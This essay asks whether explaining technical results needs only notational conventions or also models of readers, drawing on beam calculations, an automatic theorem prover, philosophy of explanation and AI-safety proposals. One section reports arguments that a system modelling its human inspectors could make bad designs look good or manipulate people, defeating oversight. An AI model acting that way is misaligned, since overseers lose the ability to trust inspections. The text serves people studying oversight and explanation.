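# Knowledge of notational conventions and models of human minds: what an explainer needs

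## The distinction and where the question comes from

Explaining a technical result takes knowledge of how people write such results down and, often, knowledge of the people who will read them. Units, symbols, programming idioms and document formats are notational conventions, which are public rules that anyone can look up. A particular reader's beliefs, attention and feelings are private, so an explainer has to infer them. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute such mental states to others and use them to predict what people will do. Teachers and engineers have both kinds of knowledge, so nobody has much reason to ask whether they could explain results with knowledge of conventions alone. The question comes up for AI systems because some safety researchers want to build systems that know a great deal about science and as little as possible about human psychology.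 Such a system would still have to report its results in a form that people can check and use.

### One beam, four kinds of knowledge

Suppose an engineer or a program has to state how far a steel floor beam will sag. The beam spans 4.0 metres, rests on a support at each end, and carries 11 kilonewtons at its middle, about the weight of a small car. The stiffness of the steel, E, is 210 gigapascals. The second moment of area, I, which measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending, is 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴. The textbook formula for the sag at midspan is δ = PL³ / (48EI), where P is the load and L is the span, and a calculator gives 0.00873015873.

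**Notational conventions** turn that string of digits into "δ = 8.7 mm". Structural engineers usually give deflections in millimetres, and inputs accurate to two significant figures justify two in the answer. These rules keep a reader from mistaking the quantity or thinking it more precise than it is. A program can apply both without any information about the reader.

**Genre norms** are a field's customs about how to compose a kind of text, including which steps writers usually leave out. A structural calculation sheet typically lists the loads, dimensions and support conditions, then gives the formula, the substituted numbers and the result, and finally compares the result with a limit. A common limit is the span divided by 360, here 11 mm, so the beam passes. Engineers leave out the derivation of the 48 from beam theory because nearly everyone who reads these sheets has seen it before,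 not because a rule of notation forbids it. The custom therefore reflects an assumption about what a typical reader knows, although a writer can follow it without thinking about the reader.

A **class-level reader model** is a set of assumptions about what a kind of reader knows and wants. A second-year student needs to see where the 48 comes from, a building inspector wants the source of the limit, and a homeowner wants to know that the plaster ceiling underneath should not crack. Choosing among these three documents requires some knowledge of students, inspectors and homeowners in general, but not of any individual reader.

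An **individual reader model** represents what one particular reader believes, attends to or feels. Suppose the inspector has misread the drawing and thinks the walls grip the beam's ends rigidly. The formula for that case has 192 in place of 48, which gives 2.2 mm, so she will conclude the sheet is wrong by a factor of four. An explainer that knew about her belief would open with a sentence on the supports. If it knew she reads on her phone between site visits, it would put the pass or fail result in the first line. If it knew a collapsed ceiling last year had left her nervous about this builder, it might explain the margin of safety at more length than is customary.

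But the ordinary sheet already states the support conditions. A writer who had never heard of this inspector and followed the custom would have given her what she needs to find her mistake, although she might not notice it.

AI safety researchers use a broader term, human model, for any representation a system has of human preferences, thinking or behaviour. The term covers both reader models. Taken literally, it also covers genre norms, since they describe how engineers behave when they write. Anyone who wants a system without human models has to choose which of these representations to exclude, and that choice determines how much the system can explain.

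### What counts as an adequate explanation

In this report, an explanation is adequate if it lets its intended reader follow, check and use the result. A looser or stricter definition would change the answer to the report's question.

A looser definition might require only that some competent reader could verify the result from the page, given enough time. The beam sheet would then pass no matter who reads it, and the inspector would be responsible for her misreading. Notational conventions and genre norms would be enough almost by definition, and even the genre norms would be optional, since a writer could print every step and leave the reader to work through them.

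A stricter definition might require that this reader gain a correct understanding. By that definition, the same sheet fails if the inspector skims past the line about supports, and no convention can prevent that. The explainer therefore needs either a model of her or a way to get feedback from her.

The working definition falls between these. "Can" requires a real ability, but not success on every occasion. "Intended reader" means that someone, not necessarily the explainer, has decided who the reader is. For example, a user can specify the class of reader by typing "for a building inspector". Some disagreements about whether conventions are enough are disagreements about the standard. Others remain once the standard is fixed, because whether actual inspectors can follow a sheet written without any thought of them is a question of fact.

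### The argument for keeping a system ignorant of people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the safety case. It is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

They first distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving a design because it looks right. In their account, human models capture the procedures. They then imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and metrics. The developers can judge these only by inspecting them. If the system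 knows about transit but nothing about what impresses inspectors, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If the system has also learned what inspectors approve of, a bad design that looks good may be easier for it to produce than a good design.

The point is about conditional probability. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and inspectors pass 95% of the good ones. If they also pass 5% of the bad ones, a design that passes is good with probability 95%. If the system can make bad designs look good enough that 90% of them pass, that probability drops to 51%, and the developers learn almost nothing from the inspection. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, they have lost an independent audit. Their analogy is a student who prepares from past tests instead of the material, so that a high score becomes weaker and weaker evidence of what the student knows.

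Removing human models does not entirely remove the problem, because developers also select for appearance when they reject odd-looking designs and debug the system until its designs look right. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of the system rather than within each run.

Explanation is a hard case for this argument because fitting an explanation to its reader uses the same knowledge that makes the reader's approval less informative. The inspectors rely on the arguments and metrics that come with the transit design, which are explanations. An explainer that knows an inspector skims past support conditions can move them to the top of the page, or it can hide a wrong one where she won't look.

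Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that only a small change in design separates a system with an accurate model of people from one that uses the model to manipulate them, so an ordinary bug could do far more damage than it would in a system without such a model. By 2021, Garrabrant was most worried that overseers could not tell whether a system was modelling people or manipulating them, and less worried that it might drift from the first to the second. He thought overseers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he had little hope that they could distinguish a legitimate use of a model of people from a manipulative one.

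Recent experience gives this some support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most attempts to train models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations, and training for true outputs can backfire by rewarding subtler deception. This is evidence that manipulation is hard to remove from systems that already know a lot about people, but it doesn't establish that withholding that knowledge would work better.

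Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that information about people is hard to keep out. A transit network is for human passengers, so merely specifying the task brings people in, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. The same is true of the beam, whose limit of span over 360 exists partly because people mind cracks in their ceilings. Ignorance of people is therefore a matter of degree, and any system that can lay out a proper calculation sheet already knows something about them. Yet Kumar and Garrabrant also advise developers to decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all. That advice is hard to reconcile with their point that some information about people gets in anyway. It also leaves little room for a class-level reader model, which is a deliberately rough model of humans.

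Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related proposal in which an AI may model minds, but only within an approved class of simple models. It suggests a possible exception for the programmers, whom the system could model well enough to understand some of their intentions but not well enough to manipulate them. The entry acknowledges that a class of models both useful and harmless may be very hard to find.

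### STEM AI and what ignorance costs

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a more concrete version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network is computing) to make sure it never considers anything else. A model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people.

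Hubinger does not think the sandbox is enough by itself, because the most capable systems of this kind would probably still develop goals that conflict with human ones, and a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could build other models that think about forbidden ones. The sandbox also limits the system's usefulness. STEM AI might bring enormous benefits through work on protein folding or nanotechnology, but it could not help align later AI systems with human aims, since its safety depends on not thinking about humans at all.

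The proposal leaves open how such a system would explain an answer. This hardly matters for a protein structure, because a biologist may need only a list of coordinates in a standard file format. A long proof or a bridge design is harder to explain, because there must be some way to decide how many inferences to put in each written step. The obvious source for the system's notation is human writing, but developers would have to filter out the information about human psychology it contains.

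Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the question with Garrabrant in February 2021, thought the whole approach gives up too much. His first objection is about performance. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of ways a system might behave, and the most useful systems take in the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that many bits understands people well, which brings back the original dangers. A system kept ignorant enough to be safe will be limited in how useful it can be.

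Applied to explanation, this turns a yes-or-no question into a question of how much information about the reader is needed. Specifying that the reader is a building inspector takes a few bits, while specifying this inspector's particular mistake takes many more, and those are harder to get. Shah's argument shows that explanations lose something when the bits are missing, but it does not establish how many an adequate explanation requires. He also saw a use for narrow systems. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as proof that some scientific work needs no model of people, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

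His other objection is about oversight. People can train a system by judging only its results, or they can also judge the reasoning behind them. Results in physics can be almost free of information about people, but judgements of reasoning reflect the reviewers' habits and standards, which the system will pick up. So a developer who insists on no human models has to give up much of the feedback that might catch a system reaching a right answer by bad reasoning. Garrabrant concluded from the same fact that this feedback adds risk, a point Shah said he had not appreciated before. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, but add perhaps 1% in a marketing system. Both expected the route without human models to fail. Garrabrant still wanted people to explore it because he trusted the alternatives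 so little, whereas Shah thought good oversight was far more likely to succeed.

This dispute bears directly on explanations. When a reviewer marks one proof clear and another obscure, the ratings contain information about the reviewer, so a system that learns to explain from them will acquire some model of its readers, even if nobody intended it.

### Scientist AI: knowledge of people without a stake in them

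*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations instead of acting in the world to imitate or please people. It is the most prominent current proposal for a non-agentic AI, one that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Scientist AI may model human beings, including liars, as it would model anything else. LawZero, the organisation developing it, works from the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about how the world turns out. The system's safety is meant to come from the absence of such preferences rather than from the limits on knowledge that STEM AI relies on.

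The 2025 paper makes human understanding of the system's reasons a core safety requirement. Explanations start as a summary, and a person or another AI can then ask for deeper and deeper justification of any part. Bengio and colleagues expect the explanations to be readable because training favours compact causal theories written in mathematics or ordinary language, the form human science already takes. They accept that the system will also make quick intuitive predictions that nobody can fully interpret without such questioning.

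A newer version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), splits the work between a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in natural language that bear on it. The Predictor assigns a probability to each of these, and the system can return them with its answer as a trace, rather like a proof sketch. Statements are selected for improving the prediction, which doesn't directly favour a trace that a second-year student could follow over one that skips to the conclusion. The paper also allows that the system might never put some of its internal beliefs into words.

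The design does take the reader into account at one point. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that the Predictor is not an assistant and has no incentive to please, then gives the example of a query about whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. A guardrail uses the Predictor to forecast the effects of the Predictor's own answers. It estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. A model of what people will do with an answer thus determines whether they get one, but not how it is worded. The amount of detail depends on the reader's follow-up questions.

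### Three views

These disagreements lead to three positions on the original question. The first is that notational conventions and genre norms are enough, because they already reflect what generations of readers needed. The second is that an explainer must model the individual reader, because what needs saying depends on what that person already believes and is attending to. The third is that a rough model of the kind of reader is enough, provided that the reader can ask questions and the explainer can use them to correct the model.

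## The case that knowing the conventions is enough

Most technical explanations reach people their writers never meet. A beam calculation may go to an inspector in another city, or to someone who has to repair the building in forty years. The engineer follows the conventions for such calculations, and a competent reader looks up a symbol, fills in a skipped step or rereads a line when she needs to. People who think knowing the conventions is enough hold that explanation normally works this way. They see an explanation as a public product, like a map, that is good if it meets its field's standard, and they consider understanding it the reader's job.

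Defenders of this view can accept that readers' needs matter and argue that the field's conventions already meet them. Readers complained when documents left out too much and lost patience when they included too much, and the conventions that survived suit the people who usually read such documents. A writer who follows them can serve those readers without studying them afresh. A public standard also makes auditing easier, because two reviewers can check the same sheet against it, whereas an explanation shaped around one inspector's habits is hard for anyone else to assess.

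### Explanation as an argument

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave this view its best-known theoretical support. He published an early version of his account with Oppenheim in 1948 and developed it at length in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He held that a scientific explanation is an argument from general laws and particular conditions to a description of the thing to be explained. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) lists Hempel's four requirements: the premises must imply the conclusion or make it highly probable, include a general law that the argument needs, be testable, and be true.

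One of Hempel's examples is a pendulum that takes two seconds to complete a full swing. The law is t = 2π√(l/g), where t is the time for a full swing, l is the length and g is the acceleration of free fall, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The particular condition is that this pendulum is one metre long, which makes t two seconds. The beam sheet has the same form, with the deflection formula as the law and the load, span and stiffness as the conditions. None of the four requirements is about the reader.

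Hempel deliberately left the listener out of his account of explanation. He agreed that in everyday speech, to explain something is to make it clear to somebody, and that the same account may satisfy one person, baffle another and seem to a third to answer no question, depending on their beliefs, intelligence, critical standards and personal quirks. But he thought science needed a concept of explanation that doesn't vary with the listener, just as mathematics needs such a concept of proof. A beginner may be delighted by an argument that a mathematician rejects, but nobody concludes that it is a proof for the beginner. Once logicians had defined proof without mentioning people, they could establish far-reaching results about what can be proved.

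He also pointed out that satisfying a listener is different from giving a complete explanation. He recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. That fact would satisfy the man even if he did not know how a thermostat works. Explaining also does not mean linking the strange to the familiar. The dark night sky is familiar, yet astronomers had to explain it, because in a static universe evenly filled with stars the whole sky should be bright. The proposed explanation, that the universe is expanding, is much stranger than the darkness.

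A standard objection is that Hempel's requirements are too weak. An engineer can also use the beam formula in reverse, to deduce the cross-section's resistance to bending from a measured sag. This deduction meets all four requirements, but few people would say that the beam has its shape because it sags 8.7 mm. Hempel discussed the similar case of deducing a pendulum's length from its swing, and answered that people wrongly expect every explanation to name a cause. Others, including the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, think the right direction of explanation depends on the context of the question. An engineer explaining why she chose this beam, for example, might well start from the permitted sag.

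"The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" omits the law about butter and heat. Hempel called this an elliptical explanation and considered it harmless, since the writer could supply the missing premise on request. But he conceded that whether an omission is harmless depends on what the people involved know and take for granted, which is his most important admission for the question of conventions. He also conceded that scientists and mathematicians choose their wording with a particular kind of audience in mind. His account therefore covers what a complete explanation contains but doesn't help a writer decide how much of it to include.

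Hu's reading of Hempel has a similar gap. Hempel wrote that explanation aims at understanding, which seems to make it depend on the listener again. Hu suggests that Hempel could have judged explanations by their effect on ideal scientists, who can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows and apply the laws elsewhere. This standard is the same for everyone, but no actual student or inspector is an ideal scientist, so an explanation could meet it and still confuse its intended reader. For conventions to be enough, genre norms have to determine what to omit, and someone has to show that a machine can follow those norms.

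### A prover that writes like a mathematician

Mohan Ganesalingam, a computer scientist and linguist, and the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers built such a machine in 2013. *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2016) describes the program, which solves elementary problems and writes up the solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. Today's language models write more fluently, but they learned from enormous amounts of human text, which makes it hard to say what they know about people. The prover, by contrast, is about 3,300 lines of code that anyone can read.

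One of its problems is to show that if two sets A and B are open, so is their overlap, A ∩ B. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it, meaning a distance within which all other points also belong to the set. In the proof, any point x in the overlap has room η (eta) in A and room θ (theta) in B, so the smaller distance works for both.

The prover keeps a list of statements it may assume and a list of targets it has to prove. It also has a list of permitted moves in order of priority, and at each step it makes the first one that applies. It never goes back to try another route. If no move applies, it stops.

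The write-up stage has a template for each kind of move, such as "since [facts], [deduced fact]", and fills in the blanks. Rules of notation turn the internal formula open(A) into "A is open" and less_than(a, b) into "a < b". The program then joins the sentences and removes repetition between neighbouring ones. In the table, y is any nearby point, d(x, y) is its distance from x, and δ (delta) is the margin around x that the prover must find.

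| What the prover does | First draft | After removing repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Splits up the assumption about x | "Since x ∈ A ∩ B, x ∈ A and x ∈ B." | "Then x ∈ A and x ∈ B." |
| Uses the fact that A is open | "Since A is open and x ∈ A, there exists η > 0 …" | "Therefore, since A is open, there exists η > 0 …" |
| Works out how small δ must be | "Since d(x, y) < δ, d(x, y) < η if δ ≤ η." | "Then d(x, y) < η if δ ≤ η …" |

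The last column could come from a student's homework. To get there, the program relies on several rules about what to leave out:

- Some moves print nothing. The prover discards assumptions it has used up, and splits a target of the form "P and Q" into two, without comment.
- Applying a general rule to a particular case counts as one step. Fermat's little theorem says that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by p. A formal derivation about 3 and 997 would first write out the special case, "if 997 is prime and 3 is not a multiple of 997, then …", and next observe that both conditions hold. Mathematicians skip the special case, so the prover does too.
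- The program may use a result from its library, a store of background facts, without proving it or even mentioning it. One such fact is that if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c.
- If the previous sentence has just given a reason, the next one does not repeat it.

Ganesalingam and Gowers justify the last of these rules with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give no more information than the conversation requires. Grice's principle concerns listeners, but the program applies it by checking whether the same formula appears in the previous sentence, which requires no information about who is listening.

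Earlier systems lacked good rules for what to omit. Ganesalingam and Gowers reproduce a proof from an early program by Amy Felty and Dale Miller that includes the phrase "by modus ponens" for an inference, which no mathematician would bother to write. A later program, which put proofs from a system called Nuprl into English, cites a lemma for the fact that the largest of several numbers doesn't depend on how they are grouped. Both programs used correct notation and grammatical English, and mathematicians can decipher their proofs, but the effort is enough to put most of them off.

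Gowers and Ganesalingam (2013), in *Answers, results of polls, and a brief description of the program*, report that they spent about three years designing the problem-solving method, ten days programming it and another ten days on the write-up of its proofs, for which they used what they call "rather crude methods". The write-up was easy because the prover already reasoned in steps of the size that mathematicians use, so the short time does not show that conventions are easy to learn. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, credits the readable output to how closely the program mirrors mathematicians' thinking. Ganesalingam and Gowers found no way to add such prose to a conventional prover afterwards, and compare the difficulty to recovering a readable program from machine code. Most of the decisions about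 what to omit were therefore made before the write-up began.

### What readers made of the proofs

Gowers and Ganesalingam tested the write-ups twice on Gowers's blog. Without saying why, they asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove five results that the program had also proved. In March 2013 Gowers posted all fifteen proofs in random order and asked readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style. He held back the responses until the end so that readers would not influence one another. Nobody suspected that the program had written five of the proofs.

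On 2 April he revealed the trick and invited readers to pick out the program's proof of each result. They could say they were certain, thought so but were unsure, or had no idea. A link on the front page of the technology site Hacker News more than tripled the number of voters within hours. The shares below are calculated from the final counts.

| Problem | Votes | Picked the program | Certain and right | Certain and wrong | No idea |
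|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 50% | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 476 | 57% | 29% | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 377 | 43% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| 4 | 322 | 50% | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 368 | 61% | 30% | 8% | 13% |

Random guessing would have found the program a third of the time, so readers could tell the difference to some extent. One clue was that all the program's proofs ended with "we are done", which many commenters noticed. Even so, over a third of the votes cast with certainty were wrong. On problem 3, before the link appeared, more voters had picked the undergraduate than the program.

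The polls measured whether the proofs could pass for human work, not whether they explained anything, and a muddled student's proof could also pass. Nobody tested whether readers could reconstruct an argument afterwards or find a planted error. The ratings and comments from the first experiment are more relevant and less favourable. For most of the problems, readers preferred the human versions, although they criticized those harshly too.

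Three complaints about the program stood out. It spelled out distances where both students had used the open ball, a standard shorthand for the set of all points within a given distance of a centre. It often did not state what it was about to prove. And it explained at length how it had chosen δ, where a mathematician would write "let δ be the smaller of η and θ" and let the reader see that it works.

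All three are failures to follow custom, and Ganesalingam and Gowers thought they could correct each by changing rules or data. For the last, they planned two styles, a concise proof and a longer account of how the program found it. That complaint is awkward, though, for anyone who wants to use explanations to check a machine. The write-ups faithfully follow the program's moves in order and hide none of its working, and readers disliked some of that working. The concise style would please them more but reveal less about how the program got its answer.

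### Worked solutions in algebra

Software for teaching algebra produces explanations of a simpler kind. In *MathXpert*, Beeson describes a program that can generate complete step-by-step solutions, from elementary algebra to the hardest limits and integrals in a university calculus course. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, such software can subtract 5 from both sides, divide by 3 and print each line with the operation that produced it. The rules of algebra guarantee that each line is correct, and the custom of performing one operation at a time makes the solution easy to follow. A student who doesn't see why a line is true can look at the name of the operation.

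MathXpert supports the convention view less than it seems to. Students normally use it for help in building their own solutions, and Beeson designed it around the needs of learners. His paper *The user model in Mathpert, an expert system for learning mathematics* (1989) is about how the program, then called Mathpert, represents the student. The rules of algebra determine which steps are valid, but not whether a calculus student still wants to see 5 subtracted from both sides.

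### Where the knowledge of readers went

One objection to all these examples is that the programmers knew their readers and built that knowledge into the rules. Ganesalingam and Gowers trained as mathematicians and were writing for mathematicians. They adjusted the wording until they themselves judged that the proofs had what they called "the right sort of flow".

The prover's library illustrates the objection, because a user has to assemble it afresh for many problems and decide what the proof may take for granted. A reviewer of the paper asked the program to prove that if f is a continuous function and U is a closed set (one that contains the limits of its own sequences), then the points that f sends into U also form a closed set. The default library lacked the necessary facts about sequences. With one more rule, the program found a proof, but half of it was spent showing from scratch that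 continuous functions preserve limits. When Ganesalingam and Gowers added that fact to the library, the proof became much shorter. If they had asked the program to prove the added fact, it would have just cited it.

The same program gives a long proof, a short one or an empty one, depending on what a person puts in the library. That choice amounts to a model of a class of readers. A first-year student may need an argument about limits that a graduate student would find tedious. Ganesalingam and Gowers acknowledge that undergraduates have to learn what they may assume in a proof, and that the right contents of the library vary from problem to problem. They hoped to rank the library's results from basic to advanced so that a user could set a cut-off, but the user would still have to know where to set it.

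The choice of subject also helped, because the program handles only routine problems, which its designers define as those that people solve without consciously backtracking. Proofs for these problems are unusually easy to organise, since each sentence follows from the premises or from earlier sentences. Ganesalingam and Gowers say that text generation in general draws on models of the intended audience, and that simple proofs let them avoid much of this. Even on routine problems, the program tended to produce slightly odd wording when the problem was new, and it couldn't write "similarly" when the second half of an argument mirrored the first.

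The judges were also a favourable audience. The Aperiodical's *Gowers needs you for an experiment concerning mathematical writing* passed on the invitation to people who knew about metric spaces, the branch of mathematics from which the problems came, and who had therefore already learned the conventions. The Hacker News voters were probably a more mixed group, but they were only trying to identify the machine's proofs. Neither experiment shows how well the proofs would work for a reader new to open sets.

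Defenders of the convention view can accept all of this and reply that the finished program still contains no model of anyone. It has no record of a reader, and it prints the same text for a given proof whoever is reading. The people who wrote the rules needed to understand mathematicians, just as the designers of the standard format for calculation sheets needed to understand engineers. But an engineer can use the format without that understanding, and so can a machine. If someone has to choose the library, the user can do it, because the user knows who the intended reader is.

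For individual readers I find no flaw in this reply, and

 it matters for safety. The prover has nothing with which to predict what a particular inspector will overlook, so it cannot exploit her. Kumar and Garrabrant's milder concern does remain, since the designers kept adjusting the rules until the proofs looked right to them.

The reply is less convincing if "human models" has the broad sense that safety researchers use. The order of the prover's moves imitates how mathematicians think, and its designers made it discard used-up assumptions mainly because people do, although this hardly affects the output. A strict ban on representing human thinking would rule out the program and the step sizes that made its proofs readable, though a ban on modelling what particular people believe would not affect it.

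The reply also depends on designers staying involved. When blog readers complained about the missing open balls and the laboured choice of δ, the program could not use their comments. Ganesalingam and Gowers read them and worked out the changes themselves.

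## The case that an explainer must model the individual reader

Some people hold that the main part of explaining is finding out what a particular reader knows and expects, a task the prover left to its designers. On this view, a rule written in advance for a typical reader cannot replace that work, because a particular reader may be confused about something a typical reader is not. Philosophers first argued for this view, and researchers who built advice-giving programs and robots then tried to state exactly what a model of the reader would contain.

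### Explaining to somebody

Hempel compared explanation with proof, which is valid no matter who reads it, whereas the philosopher Peter Achinstein classed explanation with warning and promising, which people do to somebody. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, summarise Achinstein's three conditions for a speaker to explain to a hearer why something is so. The speaker must intend the hearer to understand why, must believe that the answer is correct, and must intend the words themselves to produce the understanding, so telling the hearer which book to look in does not count. Kass and Finin illustrate the role of intention with a sign that reads "Flammable Liquid: No Smoking". A passer-by may realise from the sign that a flame could make the liquid explode, but the sign does not explain this, because whoever put it up only meant to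 warn people.

Achinstein's conditions include a hearer in the definition of explaining but require the explainer to know little about her. She need not understand the explanation, or even be listening. For example, an engineer who prepares a beam calculation for whoever inspects the building intends that person to understand it, but doesn't know who it will be.

Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question asks why one thing is the case and not some set of alternatives, and that the words alone seldom settle which alternatives the speaker has in mind. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that it was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery shops. "Why does the beam sag 8.7 mm?" is ambiguous in the same way, and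 no rule of notation settles which question is meant. An inspector who expected 2.2 mm needs to hear about the supports, while a homeowner who expected no sag at all needs to hear that every loaded beam bends a little.

But the person asking can usually say what she has in mind. If the inspector asks why the answer is 8.7 and not 2.2, the explainer has most of what it needs and can ignore her other beliefs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) applies this idea to planning software by turning the user's question into an extra constraint on the problem. Van Fraassen's point shows that an explainer needs more information than a bare "why?" provides, but not that the information must come from a model of someone's mind.

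Paul Grice argued that to mean something is to intend a hearer to recognise what you intend. He also proposed maxims that cooperative speakers follow: say what you believe, say as much as the purpose requires and no more, and be relevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed the last of these into relevance theory, which researchers have tested by asking strangers the time and noting who rounds the answer. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) summarises the theory as saying that a statement is more relevant to a person the more true conclusions it leads her to and the less effort it takes her. Both quantities differ between readers, so the derivation of the 48 in the beam formula teaches a student something but wastes an engineer's time.

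This account describes conversation convincingly. It applies less directly to documents, whose writers often cannot know who will read them. It also leaves much of the mind-reading to the hearer, since she has to recognise the speaker's intention. An inspector who sees the support conditions at the top of a sheet can infer that the writer thought they mattered, even if the writer had never heard of her.

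### Kass and Finin's argument from varied users

Robert Kass and Tim Finin made the most explicit argument for modeling the individual reader. They were writing about expert systems, programs that give advice by applying knowledge collected from specialists. In a survey they cite, physicians judged that the most important requirement for such a program was the ability to explain its reasoning.

1. A good explanation is one that the explainer can expect to succeed. It serves the hearer's goals, rests on premises she accepts and uses terms she knows.
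2. These are all facts about the hearer, so a program that explains anything embodies assumptions about them, even if its designer never wrote them down.
3. One fixed set of assumptions suits every user only if the users are alike.
4. Many systems have users who are not alike. Some people who want investment advice know what a bond is, and others don't.
5. To explain things well to all of them, such a system needs an explicit model of each user.

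Kass and Finin limit the conclusion in two ways. They accept that a program can produce explanations without considering the hearer, and claim only that it can't produce good ones that way. They also accept that if the users are alike, the designer can build the right assumptions in once. That exception covers the theorem prover, which mathematicians wrote for mathematicians, but not a system whose results go to inspectors, students and homeowners.

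### Inferring beliefs from a conversation

Kass and Finin's program GUMAC built its models of users by following the conversation between the user and an investment adviser. It was their answer to the worry that nobody could supply a model of every user. They developed its rules after studying transcripts of a Philadelphia radio phone-in about personal finance. Several of the rules assume that a cooperative speaker follows Grice's maxims, and so treat what she says as evidence of what she believes.

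- A user who mentions her $10,000 Treasury bill at 7½% interest presumably knows something about Treasury bills, face values and interest rates.
- A user presumably thinks that her answer is relevant to the question. If the adviser asks for her yearly income and she talks about her property tax, GUMAC concludes that she believes, wrongly, that property tax is needed to work out income.
- If she leaves out something the adviser needs, she may not know the purpose of the question, may not see that the missing fact matters, may think the adviser can do without it, or may be unable to supply it.
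- If she knows about savings accounts, checking accounts and certificates of deposit, she probably also has the general idea of a bank security.

These are default conclusions, which GUMAC keeps until it meets evidence against them.

Kass and Finin then imagine two men with the same finances, each with $10,000 to invest. When the adviser asks about yearly income, the first man gives his salary, his wife's salary and the income from their investments. The second gives only his own salary, and the adviser has to ask whether he is married, whether his wife works and what she earns. The adviser tells both to buy growth stocks but explains the advice differently. With the first man, the adviser goes almost straight to the choice of investment, stopping only to introduce "debt securities", a term he has not used, through bank securities and Treasury bills, which he has shown he knows about. With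 the second, the adviser starts earlier in the reasoning, explaining that he has few obligations because his loans are small and he has no dependants.

This example illustrates the idea without testing it. GUMAC could not generate explanations, so Kass and Finin wrote both explanations themselves and translated the users' sentences into formal notation by hand. They did not try the explanations on real investors, and they acknowledged that nobody yet had an objective way to compare the quality of two explanations.

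Kass and Finin's discussion of the example also supports less than they wanted. They say that the short explanation would lose the novice, but that the experienced investor would probably understand the long one, although he might skip parts of it. The long version is therefore adequate for both men unless the experienced investor gives up on it, and the individual model mainly saves him time. The two men also differ so neatly that the labels "novice" and "experienced" would have produced nearly the same pair of texts. Kass and Finin suggested that a practical system should start from a model of the average user and refine it during the conversation. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris, who were building an explanation generator at the time, later argued that feedback from users could make up for unreliable models of them.

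### Explanation as a change to somebody's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University gave the view a mathematical form in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They criticised earlier planning programs for delivering what they called a soliloquy, a justification in terms of the program's own model that might mean nothing to the listener. In their account, an explanation changes the listener's model.

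A robot's planning program works from a model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. Call the robot's model Mᴿ and the person's model of the same task Mᴴ. Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan would fail there, and let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot chooses a plan π\* that has the lowest cost in its own model, so C(π\*, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ). The plan puzzles the person if C(π\*, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ), because she thinks there is a better one. A complete explanation is a set of changes that turns Mᴴ into a new model M′ in which C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′). Every change must agree with Mᴿ, so the robot may tell her only what is true according to its own model. The smallest such set is a minimally complete explanation.

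Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. To carry a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The person knows none of this and thinks that Fetch can simply drive. If each action costs 1, her view of the plan depends on what she learns:

| What she learns | Cheapest plan in her model | Cost of Fetch's plan in her model |
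|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down: 3 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down: 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down: 4 | Infinite, since she thinks tucking leaves the torso up |
| Moving requires both | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down: 5 | Infinite, for the same reason |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down: 4 | 4 |

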